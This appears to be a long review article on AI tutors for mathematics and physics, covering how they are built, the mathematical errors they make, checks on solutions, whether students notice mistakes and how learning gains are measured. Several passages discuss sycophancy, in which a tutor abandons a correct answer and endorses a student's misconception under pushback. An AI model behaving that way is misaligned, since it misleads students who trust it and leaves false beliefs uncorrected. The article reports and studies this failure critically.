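# AI tutors in mathematics and physics: reliability, safety and evidence of learning

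## How an AI tutor works and what can go wrong

An AI tutor is software that teaches through conversation. A student working on a mathematics or physics problem types a question or an attempted answer, and the software replies with an explanation, a hint or a question of its own. The replies come from a large language model (LLM). An LLM is a program that learns to predict what comes next in a very large body of text, which enables it to answer questions and hold a conversation. Students began using one such program, ChatGPT, soon after its release in November 2022, and many used it simply to get answers, as Barshay (2026) recounts in *Students didn't get answers from Khanmigo. They didn't want its questions, either*. Khan Academy, a nonprofit with a large library of free online exercises, released Khanmigo in 2023 as an alternative that would withhold the answer and ask guiding questions.

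Teaching someone to solve a problem is different from solving it. In their survey of the field, *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?*, Adak, Hazra and colleagues (2026) point out that a model trained to be correct will usually give the whole solution, while a good tutor often withholds it and points to the mistake.

### From language model to tutor

The easiest way to make an LLM act as a tutor is to instruct it to. A developer writes instructions that precede the conversation and take priority over anything the student types. Google's *LearnLM* (2024) distinguishes hard constraints in such instructions ("do not reveal the answer") from soft ones, such as keeping a motivating tone, which are harder to verify. ChatGPT's study mode initially relied on instructions alone. OpenAI's *Introducing study mode* (2025) says the company wrote them with teachers and other specialists, and acknowledges that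 this method would lead to some inconsistent behaviour and mistakes across conversations.

Training changes the model itself. Google's team collected example conversations and opened each with its own instruction describing the teaching in it, so that the model would learn to connect the two. Vague instructions were counterproductive, since a model learns to ignore an instruction that doesn't help it predict the tutor's next line. The team then asked people to rate replies by how closely they followed the instructions, trained a second model on those ratings, and used its scores to adjust the tutor. This later stage (reinforcement learning) worked much better than the examples alone. A known drawback of training on tutoring dialogue is that it can make a model worse at facts and reasoning, as it did in a 2024 experiment that Adak and colleagues cite. Google mixed its teaching data into the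 ordinary training of its Gemini models partly to avoid this. The company has since built LearnLM's teaching abilities into Gemini, according to *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025), a report by Google and the mathematics platform Eedi.

An LLM that has been instructed or trained to teach can still get the mathematics wrong. DiCerbo's *Khanmigo Math Computation and Tutoring Updates*, written when Khanmigo ran on GPT-4 Omni, a 2024 model, explains that an LLM asked for a number predicts the most probable digits, which are sometimes wrong. Newer reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer, make such mistakes much less often, but the remedies are still instructive. Khan Academy gave Khanmigo a calculator and the human-written steps, hints and solutions for each exercise. It added the written material after manually reviewing conversations and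 finding that Khanmigo was more accurate when it had them.

That works only for problems already in the library. *Methodologies for Improving the Quality of AI Tutoring in K-12 Education* (Udeshi, Khazenzon and colleagues, 2026) describes what happens when a student brings a mathematics problem from elsewhere. A reasoning model, OpenAI's o3-mini, generates a solution and step-by-step hints, and the tutor refers to those, but no person has checked the solution.

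### Kinds of tutor, and the software that came before

Products combine these components differently. *AI Tutoring is Not a Monolith*, an August 2026 brief from the Stanford SCALE Initiative, separates general-purpose tools from tools made for education and arranges tutoring models by how much human contact they keep.

A general chatbot is the least structured kind of AI tutor. It responds to whatever the student types and, by default, presents information. A study mode adds teaching instructions to the same chatbot, but the student can switch it off mid-conversation, which is a weakness when homework is due the next day. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* announced a version with learning features and stronger protections. OpenAI automatically places anyone it estimates to be under 18 in this version. ChatGPT had 1.2 billion users by October 2026, according to OpenAI's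 *Helping teens learn, plan, and shape the future of AI*, so a general chatbot is probably the first AI tutor most students use.

Khanmigo is a purpose-built tutor that sits inside the exercise page. Its instructions include the question and the correct answer, and students have no button that makes it simply give answers. Barshay reports that Khan Academy recently redesigned it so that a student who asks for help before trying a problem gets little more than a hint and some encouragement. When a student gives a wrong answer, the tutor now opens automatically and offers to work through the problem.

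In Eedi's arrangement with Google, a human tutor reviewed every message before it reached the student. LearnLM received the question, the student's wrong answer and notes on the misconception behind it. A misconception is a stable wrong idea that repeatedly produces the same error, unlike a slip. LearnLM then drafted each message, and the tutor approved the draft, edited it or wrote a new one.

All of these differ from intelligent tutoring systems, the older generation of tutoring software, in a way that matters a great deal for safety. In the older systems, people wrote the problems, hints and feedback rules in advance. *Turning Errors into Successes* (2026) calls this an authoring problem, since developers had to anticipate every possible mistake to have a hint ready for it. When a student made an unexpected mistake, the software could mark the answer wrong and display a canned hint, as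 Oreopoulos and Low (2026) put it in *One Click Away*, but it could not talk with the student about why it was wrong.

LLMs largely remove the work of writing hints in advance, but they also remove the opportunity to check them. An expert can read a stored hint before any student sees it and correct it once for everybody. An LLM writes each hint on the spot for one student, and usually nobody else reads it. *Data-Driven Hints in Intelligent Tutoring Systems* (2026) reviews both the benefits and the drawbacks. In one 2024 experiment with beginning programmers, LLM hints were personalized and contained helpful explanations, but some were misleading.

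### One turn, step by step

Suppose a student has this problem: *You throw a ball straight up at 12 m/s. Ignore air resistance and take g = 10 m/s². How high does it rise, and what is its acceleration at the highest point?* The student answers, "7.2 m, and the acceleration is zero because the ball stops."

The height is right, since 12² / (2 × 10) = 7.2 m, but the acceleration is wrong. The ball's velocity is zero at the top, but gravity still acts on it, so its acceleration is 10 m/s² downwards, as it was all the way up. Confusing velocity with acceleration is a misconception that will lead a student to get other problems wrong too.

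The tutor first has to read the problem. Typed text rarely causes trouble, but if the student photographs a worksheet, the software may misread a handwritten digit or an arrow in a diagram. DiCerbo reported that Khanmigo occasionally struggled with graphics, and Khan Academy responded by writing text descriptions of them for the model.

Next the tutor needs a correct solution, either a stored one or one that it generates. If that solution is wrong, the rest of the turn will be unreliable, because the tutor will check the student's work against it. It could, for instance, treat zero as the right acceleration and congratulate the student.

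The tutor must also assess the student's own work. Udeshi and colleagues count three kinds of mathematical error in Khanmigo's messages: stating invalid mathematics, rejecting a student's valid mathematics and accepting invalid mathematics. A tutor can easily reject valid work. If the stored answer is −10 m/s², with upwards as positive, a student who writes "10 m/s² downwards" is right, but the tutor may still say the answer is wrong.

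Khanmigo has extra software for this step. After screening the student's message for unsuitable content, it sends the message to a "Math Agent", which can run the student's mathematics as computer code. Khanmigo then adds the findings to the material the model uses to write its reply. The agent slows the reply down, so Khan Academy now runs it only in mathematics courses, and a mechanics exercise in a physics course would go without it. The agent might not help much with this answer anyway, since the arithmetic is correct and the error is in the student's belief about the ball.

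After finding an error, the tutor still has to work out what kind it is. If it treats "zero" as a careless slip, it may ask the student to look again, and the student will see nothing wrong. If it treats the formula as the problem, it will explain how to find the height, which this student can already do. The student's past work would help to tell these cases apart, but Khan Academy notes that Khanmigo is given the current problem without automatically being given the student's earlier performance. Khan Academy's tests suggest that adding a summary of recent attempts helps a little. There is little research on this step. Of 88 studies that Adak and colleagues coded, only 20 had the tutor explicitly estimate the student's knowledge, and 14 of those used the estimate to choose what to do next.

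The tutor next decides what to tell the student, and this is the step where tutoring differs most from problem solving. A good reply is "If the velocity and the acceleration were both zero at the top, what would the ball do next?" This is scaffolding, help that lets the student take the next step alone, because the student can see that such a ball would hang in the air. The tutor might instead give the answer away, or keep asking questions after the student has understood or lost patience. It might also give in if the student objects that the teacher said the acceleration was zero. Giving in would be an instance of sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with the user at the expense of the truth.

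A well-chosen hint can still fail because of how it is presented. It may come in the fourth paragraph of a reply that a 14-year-old will not finish, or its formula may appear as raw LaTeX, the code that software must convert into readable mathematical notation.

The last step is the student's next attempt, which is also the tutor's best evidence of whether the hint worked. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because a reply like "Oh, so 10 downwards" may show understanding or a good guess at the expected answer. Khan Academy therefore counts success on the next problem only when the student does it without Khanmigo's help. The student may also not reply at all, and Oreopoulos and Low found that students given Khanmigo mostly did not use it.

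### What "safe" means for a tutor

Most safety testing of LLMs looks for toxic, illegal or dangerous output. It would not flag anything in the ball example, yet the student could come away with a false belief about motion, or with the right answer but no idea why it is right. Researchers have proposed definitions of safety failure, some broader than others, that include such outcomes.

In *SAFETUTORS*, Hazra, Ghuku and colleagues (2026) define a safe tutor as one that both avoids harm and teaches well. Avoiding harm covers inappropriate content and harmful patterns of feedback, while teaching well means correcting misconceptions, supporting reasoning and leaving the student in charge of the learning. They judge both over whole conversations. Their list of risks has 11 categories and 48 subdivisions, from fabricated science to emotional attachment to the tutor. In their example, a student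 solving 3x + 5 = 20 asks whether x = 2, and the tutor replies that x = 5 and shows the full derivation. They class this reply as unsafe, although it is correct and clear, because it leaves the student nothing to do. A safe tutor would ask the student to substitute 2 into the equation and check the result.

Kasneci and Kasneci (2026), in *Sycophancy is an Educational Safety Risk*, define educational safety more narrowly, as the extent to which a tutor in real use avoids making lasting misconceptions, misplaced confidence or overreliance more likely. They focus on one failure, in which the tutor has reason to correct a false claim but backs down when the student pushes back.

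The two definitions can lead to different judgements of the same reply in the ball example. "No, it is 10 m/s² downwards, because gravity never switches off" fails the standard of Hazra and colleagues if a question could have led the student to the answer. By the narrower standard it is a good correction, at least until the student comes to rely on such replies. If the student cites the teacher's notes and the tutor replies that zero is fine, that reply fails both standards.

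Kasneci and Kasneci argue that a tutor's polite agreement with a misconception is a safety matter because students trust a tutor and seldom verify what it tells them, so a false belief can take hold where someone should have corrected it. They also set out the objection that polite agreement is a flaw in teaching quality, that better instructions or product design can fix it, that existing tests of factual accuracy already cover it, and that calling it a safety problem dilutes the word. They raise two related worries, that a tutor may be right to defer to a teacher's conventions and that blunt correction can put some students off. In response to these worries, they accept warmth, caution and deference, and say a tutor fails only if it endorses or substantially blurs a misconception after pressure to agree.

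The objection looks weakest in its claim about existing tests. In a factual test, a model answers each question once, so it can pass and still back down when a student insists. The complaint about the word "safety" is harder to dismiss. Kasneci and Kasneci acknowledge they have not shown that these retreats cause lasting misconceptions, and the case for "safety" over "quality" rests mostly on the harm being lasting. The complaint is stronger against the joint definition, which counts overly complex explanations and support that challenges students too little among its risks. Calling every full solution unsafe would also be odd, since Khan Academy deliberately shows students worked examples. There is still a case for testing tutors on these failures before students use them, whatever the test is called.

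### How to tell whether students learned

To find out whether a tutor helps or harms learning, researchers have to study students, but comparing users with non-users isn't enough. Students who choose to practise a lot may have done well anyway. Oreopoulos and Low note that the strongest results for learning platforms often come from a small, self-selected minority of heavy users.

A randomized trial deals with this by assigning the tutor at random. The groups then differ at the start only by chance, so researchers can attribute a later difference to the tutor if it is larger than chance would plausibly produce. Oreopoulos and Low ran such a trial in 18 Tennessee middle schools. They randomly picked one or two of the three grades in each school to use Khan Academy with Khanmigo in remedial sessions, while the other grades carried on as usual.

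Tests have different scales, so researchers usually report an effect size, in standard deviations (SD). The standard deviation measures how widely scores spread around their average:

d = (mean of tutored group − mean of comparison group) / SD

If the comparison group averages 60 points with an SD of 15, and the tutored group averages 61.5, then d = 1.5 / 15 = 0.1. A gain of 0.1 SD would move the median student in the comparison group from the 50th percentile to about the 54th, assuming scores follow a bell curve. The curve's height at the centre is about 0.4, so a strip 0.1 SD wide holds roughly 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.04, or 4%, of students.

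Oreopoulos and Low put the average effect of human tutoring programmes at roughly 0.3 SD, which would move a student from the 50th percentile to about the 62nd. They put the average effect of mathematics practice software at 0.05 to 0.20 SD. An effect of 0.1 SD is therefore ordinary for software, and it may be worth having if the software costs little.

The measured effect depends on what the comparison group was doing. In Tennessee, many students in that group were using other mathematics software, so the trial compares one package with another. It also cannot separate the effect of Khanmigo from that of the Khan Academy exercises, because the same students received both.

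## Wrong steps and answers, and whether students catch them

An AI tutor that works from a wrong solution can pass the mistake on to the student. Software can catch some of these mistakes before the tutor replies. Only the student can catch the rest, and students often miss them.

### Kinds of mistake

The equation x² = 5x has two solutions, 0 and 5. A model that finds both but writes 5² = 20 while checking them has made a calculation slip. If it divides both sides by x and reports only x = 5, it has taken an invalid step, because x could be 0. Treating x² as if it meant 2x would be a conceptual error. The difference matters to a student who copies the work, because a slip spoils one answer, but a student who learns to divide by x will lose solutions in other problems too.

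Zhang and Graf (2025), in *Mathematical Computation and Reasoning Errors by Large Language Models*, used similar categories when they examined the solutions of four LLMs step by step. They counted slips in copying, arithmetic or algebra as procedural errors, and misread problems, misused principles and faulty inferences between steps as conceptual errors. Procedural errors were the most frequent. Some final answers were wrong even though no step contained an identifiable error. They suggest, but did not test, that this happens because LLMs predict digits instead of computing them.

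A physics solution can have correct algebra and still describe the wrong situation. For the ball thrown straight up at 12 m/s, with g = 10 m/s² and upwards positive, the height after t seconds is 12t − 5t² metres. If the solver gets the sign of g wrong, the height becomes 12t + 5t², and the ball never comes down. If the problem gives the speed as 12 km/h and the solver treats it as 12 m/s, the ball rises 7.2 m instead of 0.56 m. A solution may also assume, without saying so, that air resistance is negligible, which is reasonable for a cricket ball but badly wrong for a beach ball. A question that asks how fast the ball hits the ground without giving its starting height has no single answer, and a good tutor would point that out and ask for the height.

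Leaving a small detail out of a problem can be enough to make a model's solution go wrong. In *Probing AI-generated physics solutions and preparing students to critique them*, Borse, Bralin and colleagues (2026) tested o4-mini, a cheaper OpenAI reasoning model from 2025, on a problem about a small sphere rolling down the inside of a spinning bowl. The model had to plot the sphere's height over time. They ran two versions of the problem five times each, one saying that the sphere started "at its rim" (the bowl's rim) and one without those words. With the full wording, the model produced the expected numerical result. Without the starting position, it still set up much of the physics, but it neglected parts of the bowl's rotational energy and of angular momentum conservation, and numerical errors led to a final result that didn't fit the rest of its solution. The test used only one rather contorted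 problem, so it gives no general error rate, but students often leave out details when they type a question from memory.

Students may also get faulty problems from the model. *When AI Evaluates Its Own Work* (2025) discusses students who ask a chatbot for extra practice problems, typically just before an exam. Without the course materials, the chatbot may write problems that are underspecified, self-contradictory or paired with wrong solutions. In one example, the model solved parts (a) to (c) correctly, then offered the approximation N ≈ mg + mv²/R for a contact force in an optional last part. That sum is exact for an object at the bottom of a vertical circle, but nothing in this problem justified the approximation. A student who had worked through three correct parts would have little reason to doubt the last one.

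*Can we trust LLMs as a tutor for our students?* (2025) sorts the errors in LLM feedback on a statistics exam by how visible they are to students. In a question about people who own dogs or cats, the feedback mentioned birds and fish, which is confusing, but a student can see that something is wrong. Six other pieces of feedback treated two measures of correlation, Pearson's and Spearman's, as interchangeable and left out that Spearman's also suits ordinal data such as rankings. A student who doesn't already know this can't tell that it is missing.

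### How mistakes add up

Suppose that each step of a solution is right with probability p, regardless of what happens in the other steps. The probability that all n steps are right is then

P(all n steps right) = pⁿ

For p = 0.99 and n = 20, this gives 0.99²⁰ ≈ 0.82, so a model that gets 99% of its steps right would make at least one error in almost a fifth of its 20-step solutions. At 95% per step, 36% of such solutions would be error-free. For a 95% chance of an error-free 20-step solution, a model would need p = 0.95^(1/20) ≈ 0.997, or roughly one error in 400 steps.

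Besides solving the problem, a tutor comments on the student's attempts and explains why they work or fail, and these statements can also be wrong. In *Beyond Final Answers* (Gupta, Reddig and colleagues, 2025), evaluators played students and asked five OpenAI models, all from 2024 or earlier, for help with the same 30 college algebra problems. The final answer was right in 88.6% of the 150 conversations, but only 56.6% of the conversations were entirely correct, averaged over two reviewers. If each conversation contained ten statements that could be wrong, and errors were independent, that figure would correspond to about 94.5% accuracy per statement, which would look quite good if each statement were tested alone.

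The formula is a useful warning, but real models don't follow it closely, partly because some steps are harder than others. Long multiplication of two five-digit numbers takes 25 single-digit products as well as the additions, and Zhang and Graf found that errors often came in the final step, when the model summed the partial products. A mistake in the steps also doesn't always make the final answer wrong. Gupta and colleagues noted six cases in which the final answer was right although the steps contained inaccuracies. Grading only final answers would miss these inaccuracies, but a student trying to learn the method would still be exposed to them.

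Models can also correct themselves. A reasoning model can return to an earlier step of its working before it answers. If it finds and repairs a share c of its errors, the chance of a clean finished solution becomes

P = (1 − (1 − p)(1 − c))ⁿ

With p = 0.99, n = 20 and four out of five errors repaired, this is 0.998²⁰, or about 0.96 instead of 0.82.

The value of c for a given model is hard to estimate and may be small. Borse and colleagues cite earlier work in which OpenAI's o3-mini followed its own written reasoning through physics problems without evaluating the intermediate steps. More checking can also make results worse. In Zhang and Graf's tests, DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, got only 4 of 30 multiplications right. Its working contained a lot of reflection on intermediate steps, and it lost track of parts needed for the answer.

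An uncorrected early mistake tends to make later ones more likely. An LLM predicts each word from all the preceding text, including its own wrong step, so what follows is often consistent with the mistake. In a conversation, this can lead the model to reject a student's correct answer. Gupta and colleagues recorded four such cases, with a person playing the student. In an article that KQED carried, a reporter described a similar experience with an early version of Khanmigo. The reporter correctly solved an algebra problem with negative exponents but had to type the answer three times before the tutor agreed. The reporter knew the answer was right, but a less confident student might have changed it after the first reply.

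### Error rates from 2024 to 2026

In an early study, Zachary Pardos and Shreya Bhandari of the University of California, Berkeley, asked ChatGPT to show how it would solve algebra and statistics problems. Its methods and answers were wrong about a third of the time, according to The Hechinger Report's coverage of their paper, published in *PLOS ONE* in May 2024.

Accuracy then rose quickly, though not with every release. Besides the conversations, Gupta and colleagues gave their five models 110 college algebra problems to solve outright. GPT-4 got 83 right and the newer GPT-4o got 107, but o1-preview, an even newer reasoning model, got only 94. GPT-4o also did best in the conversations, with 75% of its conversations entirely correct. The two reviewers agreed well overall, with a kappa (a measure of agreement that allows for chance) of about 0.82. Even so, one found 22 of o1-preview's 30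 conversations free of errors and the other found only 15.

Zhang and Graf chose tasks on which LLMs tend to fail, and wrote new problems so that the models could not have memorized the answers. One task was multiplying two five-digit numbers. Another was finding two whole numbers from their sum and product, which leads to a quadratic equation. The last was finding positive whole numbers that satisfy an equation such as 2x³ = 3y², which has x = 6 and y = 12 as one solution. Each model tried ten problems of each type three times.

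| Model | Multiplication | Sum and product | Whole-number equation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2 of 30 | 25 of 30 | 8 of 30 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 28 of 30 | 30 of 30 | 21 of 30 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 4 of 30 | 30 of 30 | 20 of 30 |
| OpenAI o1 | 30 of 30 | 30 of 30 | 25 of 30 |

GPT-4o solved 97% of Gupta and colleagues' algebra problems but got 93% of these multiplications wrong. A teacher can therefore learn rather little from an overall accuracy figure for "mathematics" about how well a model will handle a particular worksheet. *Understanding the role of large language models in supporting mathematics education* (Tsang, Wang and Yu, 2026) reviewed 131 studies published up to February 2025 and found similar variation. Models did well on many primary and secondary school tasks, but less well in calculus, statistics and probability, geometry and some languages other than English.

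All of these rates are out of date. The strongest models of late 2026 can prove research-level theorems, and school algebra is now easy for them. But companies that run tutors pay for every reply, so they have a reason to choose smaller models. Khanmigo, for instance, uses o3-mini to solve problems that students bring from elsewhere. Figures published in 2026 for smaller models range from excellent to very poor.

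o4-mini is one of the more accurate models. Bralin and Rebello (2026), in *Assessing AI in Introductory Physics Problem Solving*, chose it partly because it was affordable, and had it solve 1,203 problems from *Fundamentals of Physics*, a standard university textbook, five times each. It answered 96% of the text-only problems correctly and 79% of those with images, which introduce errors of their own. Accuracy was 94% on problems the textbook marks as easy, 88% on medium ones and 84% on hard ones. It varied less by topic, staying between 87% and 93% in every branch of physics from mechanics to quantum theory. GPT-5 graded the answers, and the researchers found 14 errors in the 600 grading decisions they checked.

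That is good enough to be useful, but textbook problems are among the most carefully worded physics problems, and such a popular book may have been in a model's training data. Bralin and Rebello also graded only the final answers. The conversations Gupta and colleagues studied suggest that the explanations would contain more errors than the answers.

*Towards Pedagogically Aligned LLM Tutors for Math Mistake Remediation* (2026) measures how often tutors' replies to students' mistakes are factually correct. A reply counts as incorrect if, for example, it changes a number from the problem or invents a detail of the student's solution. Between 95% and 97% of GPT-5's replies were correct, compared with between 16% and 59% for GPT-4.1-nano, one of OpenAI's cheapest models of 2025. GPT-5 was also the judge and may have graded its own replies leniently, but that bias could hardly explain such a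 large gap. SocraticLM, an open model built for tutoring, was correct in roughly half of its replies, partly because it asked generic questions that had little to do with the student's mistake and contained few claims that could be wrong.

Newer small models may have closed much of this gap. In *Students' Validation Criteria for AI-Generated Physics Solutions* (Suárez and González, 2026), 20 trainee physics teachers each asked a chatbot of their choice to solve a problem about the electric field of a charged rod. Seventeen used GPT-5.4 mini and three used Gemini 3 Flash, with prompts as vague as "Solve this problem". All 20 solutions had correct reasoning and results. However, the study used only one problem, and a model with a 5% error rate would still have a 36% chance of solving it correctly all 20 times.

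Studies also define errors differently, so comparing their error rates is risky. *From Solver to Tutor* (2026), a test of school mathematics tutoring, counts marking a student's correct answer wrong as a factual error, which can't occur in a test of problem solving because no student is involved. In the supervised Eedi trial, tutors flagged only five factual errors among LearnLM's 3,617 drafts, according to *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students*, but many of those drafts were short questions.

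### Checking a solution before the tutor uses it

A developer can have the model solve a problem several times and keep the most common answer. If each answer independently has a 0.9 probability of being right, at least two out of three are right with probability 0.9³ + 3 × 0.9² × 0.1 ≈ 0.97. Pardos and Bhandari tried this with ten answers per problem. According to Respan (2026), a software vendor's blog, errors fell to nearly zero in algebra, but 13% remained in statistics. The Hechinger Report also gives the 13% figure.

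A vote removes errors that vary between attempts, but not an error that the model makes every time. If a model uses the same wrong formula in six attempts out of ten, the vote will pick the wrong answer. Repeated errors seem to be common. When Bralin and Rebello accounted for each problem having five attempts, the uncertainty in their estimate of the effect of difficulty nearly doubled, which implies that o4-mini tended to get a given problem right every time or wrong every time. Ten attempts also cost about ten times as much as one, so a vote uses up some of the savings from a cheap model.

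Zhang and Graf also had pairs of models discuss each problem in a chat and check each other's reasoning. Pairing raised GPT-4o's score from 2 to 14 out of 30 on multiplication, from 25 to 30 on the sum-and-product problems, and from 8 to 15 on the whole-number equations. It raised DeepSeek-V3's score on the equations from 21 to 30. But the GPT-4o pairs still got more than half of the multiplications wrong, while o1 got all 30 right on its own. At least for arithmetic, switching to a stronger model would have been better than adding a second weak one.

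Arithmetic is also where ordinary software helps most. A calculator like Khanmigo's multiplies five-digit numbers reliably. Tsang and colleagues list code-based verification among the methods that strengthen LLMs' performance on school mathematics. But the program computes whatever the model gives it. If the model has wrongly written 12t + 5t² for the height of the ball, the software will still evaluate that expression correctly. Algebra software can confirm that two expressions are equal, or that a proposed solution satisfies an equation, but it can't check whether the equation describes the problem.

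Proofs need a stricter check, because there may be no final answer to test. *LeanTutor* (2026) describes a tutor in which the LLM handles the conversation and passes the reasoning to a theorem prover, a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows from formal rules. But the system has to translate the student's sentences into the prover's language, and a mistranslation could lead it to approve or reject something the student never claimed.

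A tutor can also use retrieval, in which software searches a trusted text for a relevant passage and adds it to the model's instructions. Levonian, Henkel and colleagues (2025), in *Designing Safe and Relevant Generative Chats for Math Learning*, tried this with GPT-3.5, a mathematics textbook and 51 real student questions about concepts. Nine educators and designers of educational technology ranked three answers to each question: one written without a textbook passage, one with light guidance to use the passage, and one with strong guidance to use it. They preferred the lightly guided answer to the one written without a passage 57.5% of the time, and to the strongly guided one 63.8% of the time.

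Those are preferences, and Levonian and colleagues did not measure whether the answers were correct. They chose retrieval partly because small errors, such as confusing the circumference of a circle, 2πr, with its area, πr², could leave a lasting misconception. A relevant textbook passage should help with that kind of mistake, but only a third of the passages the search found were at least partly relevant to the question.

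The most dependable source is a solution that a person has written for that exact problem. Khanmigo has these for Khan Academy's own exercises, and the tutor in a Harvard physics trial also worked from prewritten solutions. Such solutions largely remove the risk that the tutor will solve the problem wrongly, but it can still misjudge the student's work. It may miss errors, as *LLMs cannot spot math errors, even when allowed to peek into the solution* (2025) reports. It may also mark correct work as wrong. Gupta and colleagues found that models sometimes did this even when they had the solution, for instance because a student had written √4 where the solution had 2, or had put the terms of a sum in a different order.

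None of these checks catches everything, and a general chatbot at home may use few of them. Whatever gets through reaches the student.

### Whether students notice

*Can Learners Navigate Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots?* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2025) tested whether learners catch a chatbot's mistakes. The researchers built a chatbot for introductory statistics and programmed it to make a specific factual error about the topic the learner was studying. The participants, 177 college students and other adults, worked through practice problems and could consult the chatbot, an online textbook and search engines. They could report a problem with any reply by clicking a button below it, and they earned a small bonus for doing so.

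Participants had about a 15% chance of reporting an error, according to Stevens News' *Can Generative Chatbots that Err be Trusted Teachers?* (2025), an account by Li's university. Those whose chatbot made errors got between 25% and 30% of the practice problems right, compared with between 60% and 66% for those whose chatbot made none.

Many participants checked a reply only if it conflicted with something they already knew. That works for an expert, but a beginner often doesn't know enough to notice the error. Others assumed the chatbot knew better because it sounded fluent and confident. People who trusted it less reported its errors more often. Participants with little experience of chatbots and non-native English speakers reported fewer errors. Scores on the practice problems fell furthest among women and among people who knew little about the subject beforehand.

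The gap in scores is striking, but it doesn't measure how much harm an ordinary chatbot would do. The planted errors concerned the topic of the practice problems, whereas a real tutor makes errors less often, and they may not affect the next exercise. The study was also quasi-experimental, meaning that who saw the errors was not decided purely at random, so some of the gap may reflect differences between the groups. The scores also come from practice problems that participants did with the chatbot available. Li and colleagues do report that undetected errors harmed learning outcomes and participants' confidence in their own ability, but a test weeks later would give better evidence of how long such harm lasts.

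Physics students have shown a similar trust. In *Unreflected Acceptance*, Krupp, Steinert and Kiefer-Emmanouilidis (2023) gave physics exercises to 39 students with a background in the subject. Twenty-seven could use ChatGPT and 12 a search engine. Students mistakenly accepted nearly half of the solutions produced with ChatGPT's help as correct. They copied and pasted the exercise in 42% of queries to ChatGPT, compared with 4% of search queries. The ChatGPT of 2023 made far more mistakes than today's models, so a student who behaved the same way now would end up with fewer wrong answers. It is less clear whether students have become better at spotting the remaining mistakes.

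Prior knowledge seems to matter most. In *How do physics students evaluate artificial intelligence responses on comprehension questions?* (2023), students judged ChatGPT's answers adequately within the limits of their own knowledge. Beyond those limits, they struggled to tell a complete answer from an accurate one that missed the main point of the question. *AI Hallucination from Students' Perspective* (2026), which isn't specific to mathematics, likewise concludes that students notice obvious errors but miss flawed reasoning, because spotting it takes expertise.

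The results of two 2026 studies seem to conflict on whether solving a problem themselves helps students judge an AI's solution afterward. Borse and colleagues had 24 groups of three students in an introductory university course assess o4-mini's solution to the spinning-bowl problem. In the version they used, a picture replaced part of the text, and the model had skipped the numerical calculation that the graph required. Fifteen of the groups had first solved a simpler problem about a rolling sphere. Many of these accepted the AI's solution because it looked polished and well organized. Several others were suspicious, but because of their own misconceptions.

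In the study by Suárez and González, however, none of the 20 trainee teachers accepted the AI's solution after a first reading. Before reading it, they had listed what they would look for in a classmate's solution, then worked on the same problem in small groups for about 75 minutes. Sixteen leaned towards accepting the AI's solution but wanted to check one or two things, and the other four did not accept it.

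The disagreement is smaller than it looks. Every solution in this second study was correct, so it shows that the trainees were cautious, not that they could catch errors. It also offered them a middle option that a cautious person would naturally choose. Twelve of the 20 had failed to solve the problem, mostly because of the integrals, and they were cautious because they couldn't follow the mathematics. One wrote that it was impossible to accept the solution without understanding the integration steps. That response is honest and probably healthy, but such a student would be just as unsure about a wrong solution.

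Practice in criticizing AI solutions may work better. The other nine groups in the study by Borse and colleagues spent their half hour of preparation on an AI-generated solution to the simpler problem, guided by 15 questions about its physics, mathematics and logic. When they moved on to the bowl problem, several noticed that the model had sketched a curve it should have calculated, which was also the experts' main complaint. Others pointed out undefined symbols. Borse and colleagues treat the comparison as exploratory because there were so few groups, from only five laboratory sections.

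Students can also trust a chatbot too little. *Do Students Rely on AI?* (2025) analysed 315 conversations in which students used ChatGPT during a quiz. In 46 of them, the student ignored a correct suggestion and answered wrongly, which was more common than following an incorrect one. In another 66, the student followed correct guidance and still got the question wrong. Mirza and Rebello (2025), in *Help or Hype?*, found that students who used ChatGPT during a physics assessment generally did better than those who didn't, even though some of its answers were wrong. Students chose whether to use it, so the users may have been stronger to begin with. As models become more accurate, students who dismiss their answers will miss more correct ones.

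Teaching experience only partly protects people from being misled by wrong AI suggestions. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) compared tutors with people recruited online on decisions that arise in tutoring. When the AI suggested a wrong label without explanation, the tutors were wrong 66% of the time and the online recruits 75.5% of the time. People who saw no suggestion made significantly fewer mistakes on the same questions.

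Developers have tried to design chatbots that make students more alert to mistakes. Nagashima (2026) led a classroom experiment with 252 school students, some of whom saw a warning that the AI system might make errors. Those who saw the warning asked for significantly more hints, although the system behaved identically for both groups. But asking the same system for more hints seems a poor way to guard against its errors. Nagashima also points out that wrong information doesn't always harm learning, and cites research on worked examples that contain deliberate mistakes. Students usually know, however, that those examples contain mistakes.

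In a follow-up to the statistics experiment, *Supporting Learners' Use of Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots*, Li, Song and colleagues (2026) tested two changes to the chatbot's replies. Shorter replies helped learners detect errors that involved faulty logic, but did not lead them to consult other sources more. When the chatbot always expressed uncertainty, learners adopted fewer of its wrong answers. The effects on learning were mixed, probably because learners can't tell which replies to doubt when the chatbot sounds unsure about all of them. Stevens News reports that Li advises instructors to hold such chatbots back while students are first learning a concept, and perhaps to introduce them later, when students are revising for a test and know enough to notice errors.

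## Reading diagrams and handwriting, and finding the student's mistake

An AI tutor that has a correct solution can still misread the problem's figure or the student's written steps, or misunderstand the student's reasoning. It may then write a fluent reply about a different problem, or about a mistake the student never made.

### Diagrams, circuits and motion graphs

Most tests of figure reading come from physics, where researchers already had suitable questions in concept inventories. These are standardized multiple-choice tests of whether students understand the basic ideas of a topic, and many of their questions depend on a picture. Kortemeyer, Babayeva and colleagues (2025), in *Multilingual Performance of a Multimodal Artificial Intelligence System*, gave GPT-4o screenshots of 54 inventories. It answered 81% of text-only questions correctly and 79% of those with an unnecessary picture,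 but only 49% of those that depended on the picture. The text-only questions were screenshots too, so reading print wasn't the main problem.

GPT-4o's accuracy also varied with the language of the test. On the Force Concept Inventory, a widely used mechanics test with five options per question, it scored 74% in Portuguese and 20% in Punjabi, which is no better than guessing.

By mid-2025, reasoning models did much better on some kinds of picture. *Multimodal large language models and physics visual tasks* (Polverini and Gregorcic, 2025) tested 15 models on 102 questions, nearly all of which required looking at a picture, and asked each question ten times. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for five of the models.

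| Model | Circuits and fields | Motion graphs | Quantum diagrams | Lenses and mirrors | All questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 87.4 | 88.5 | 74.0 | 45.5 | 76.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 87.4 | 84.2 | 72.0 | 51.5 | 75.8 |
| o4-mini | 91.9 | 73.5 | 69.6 | 39.5 | 71.5 |
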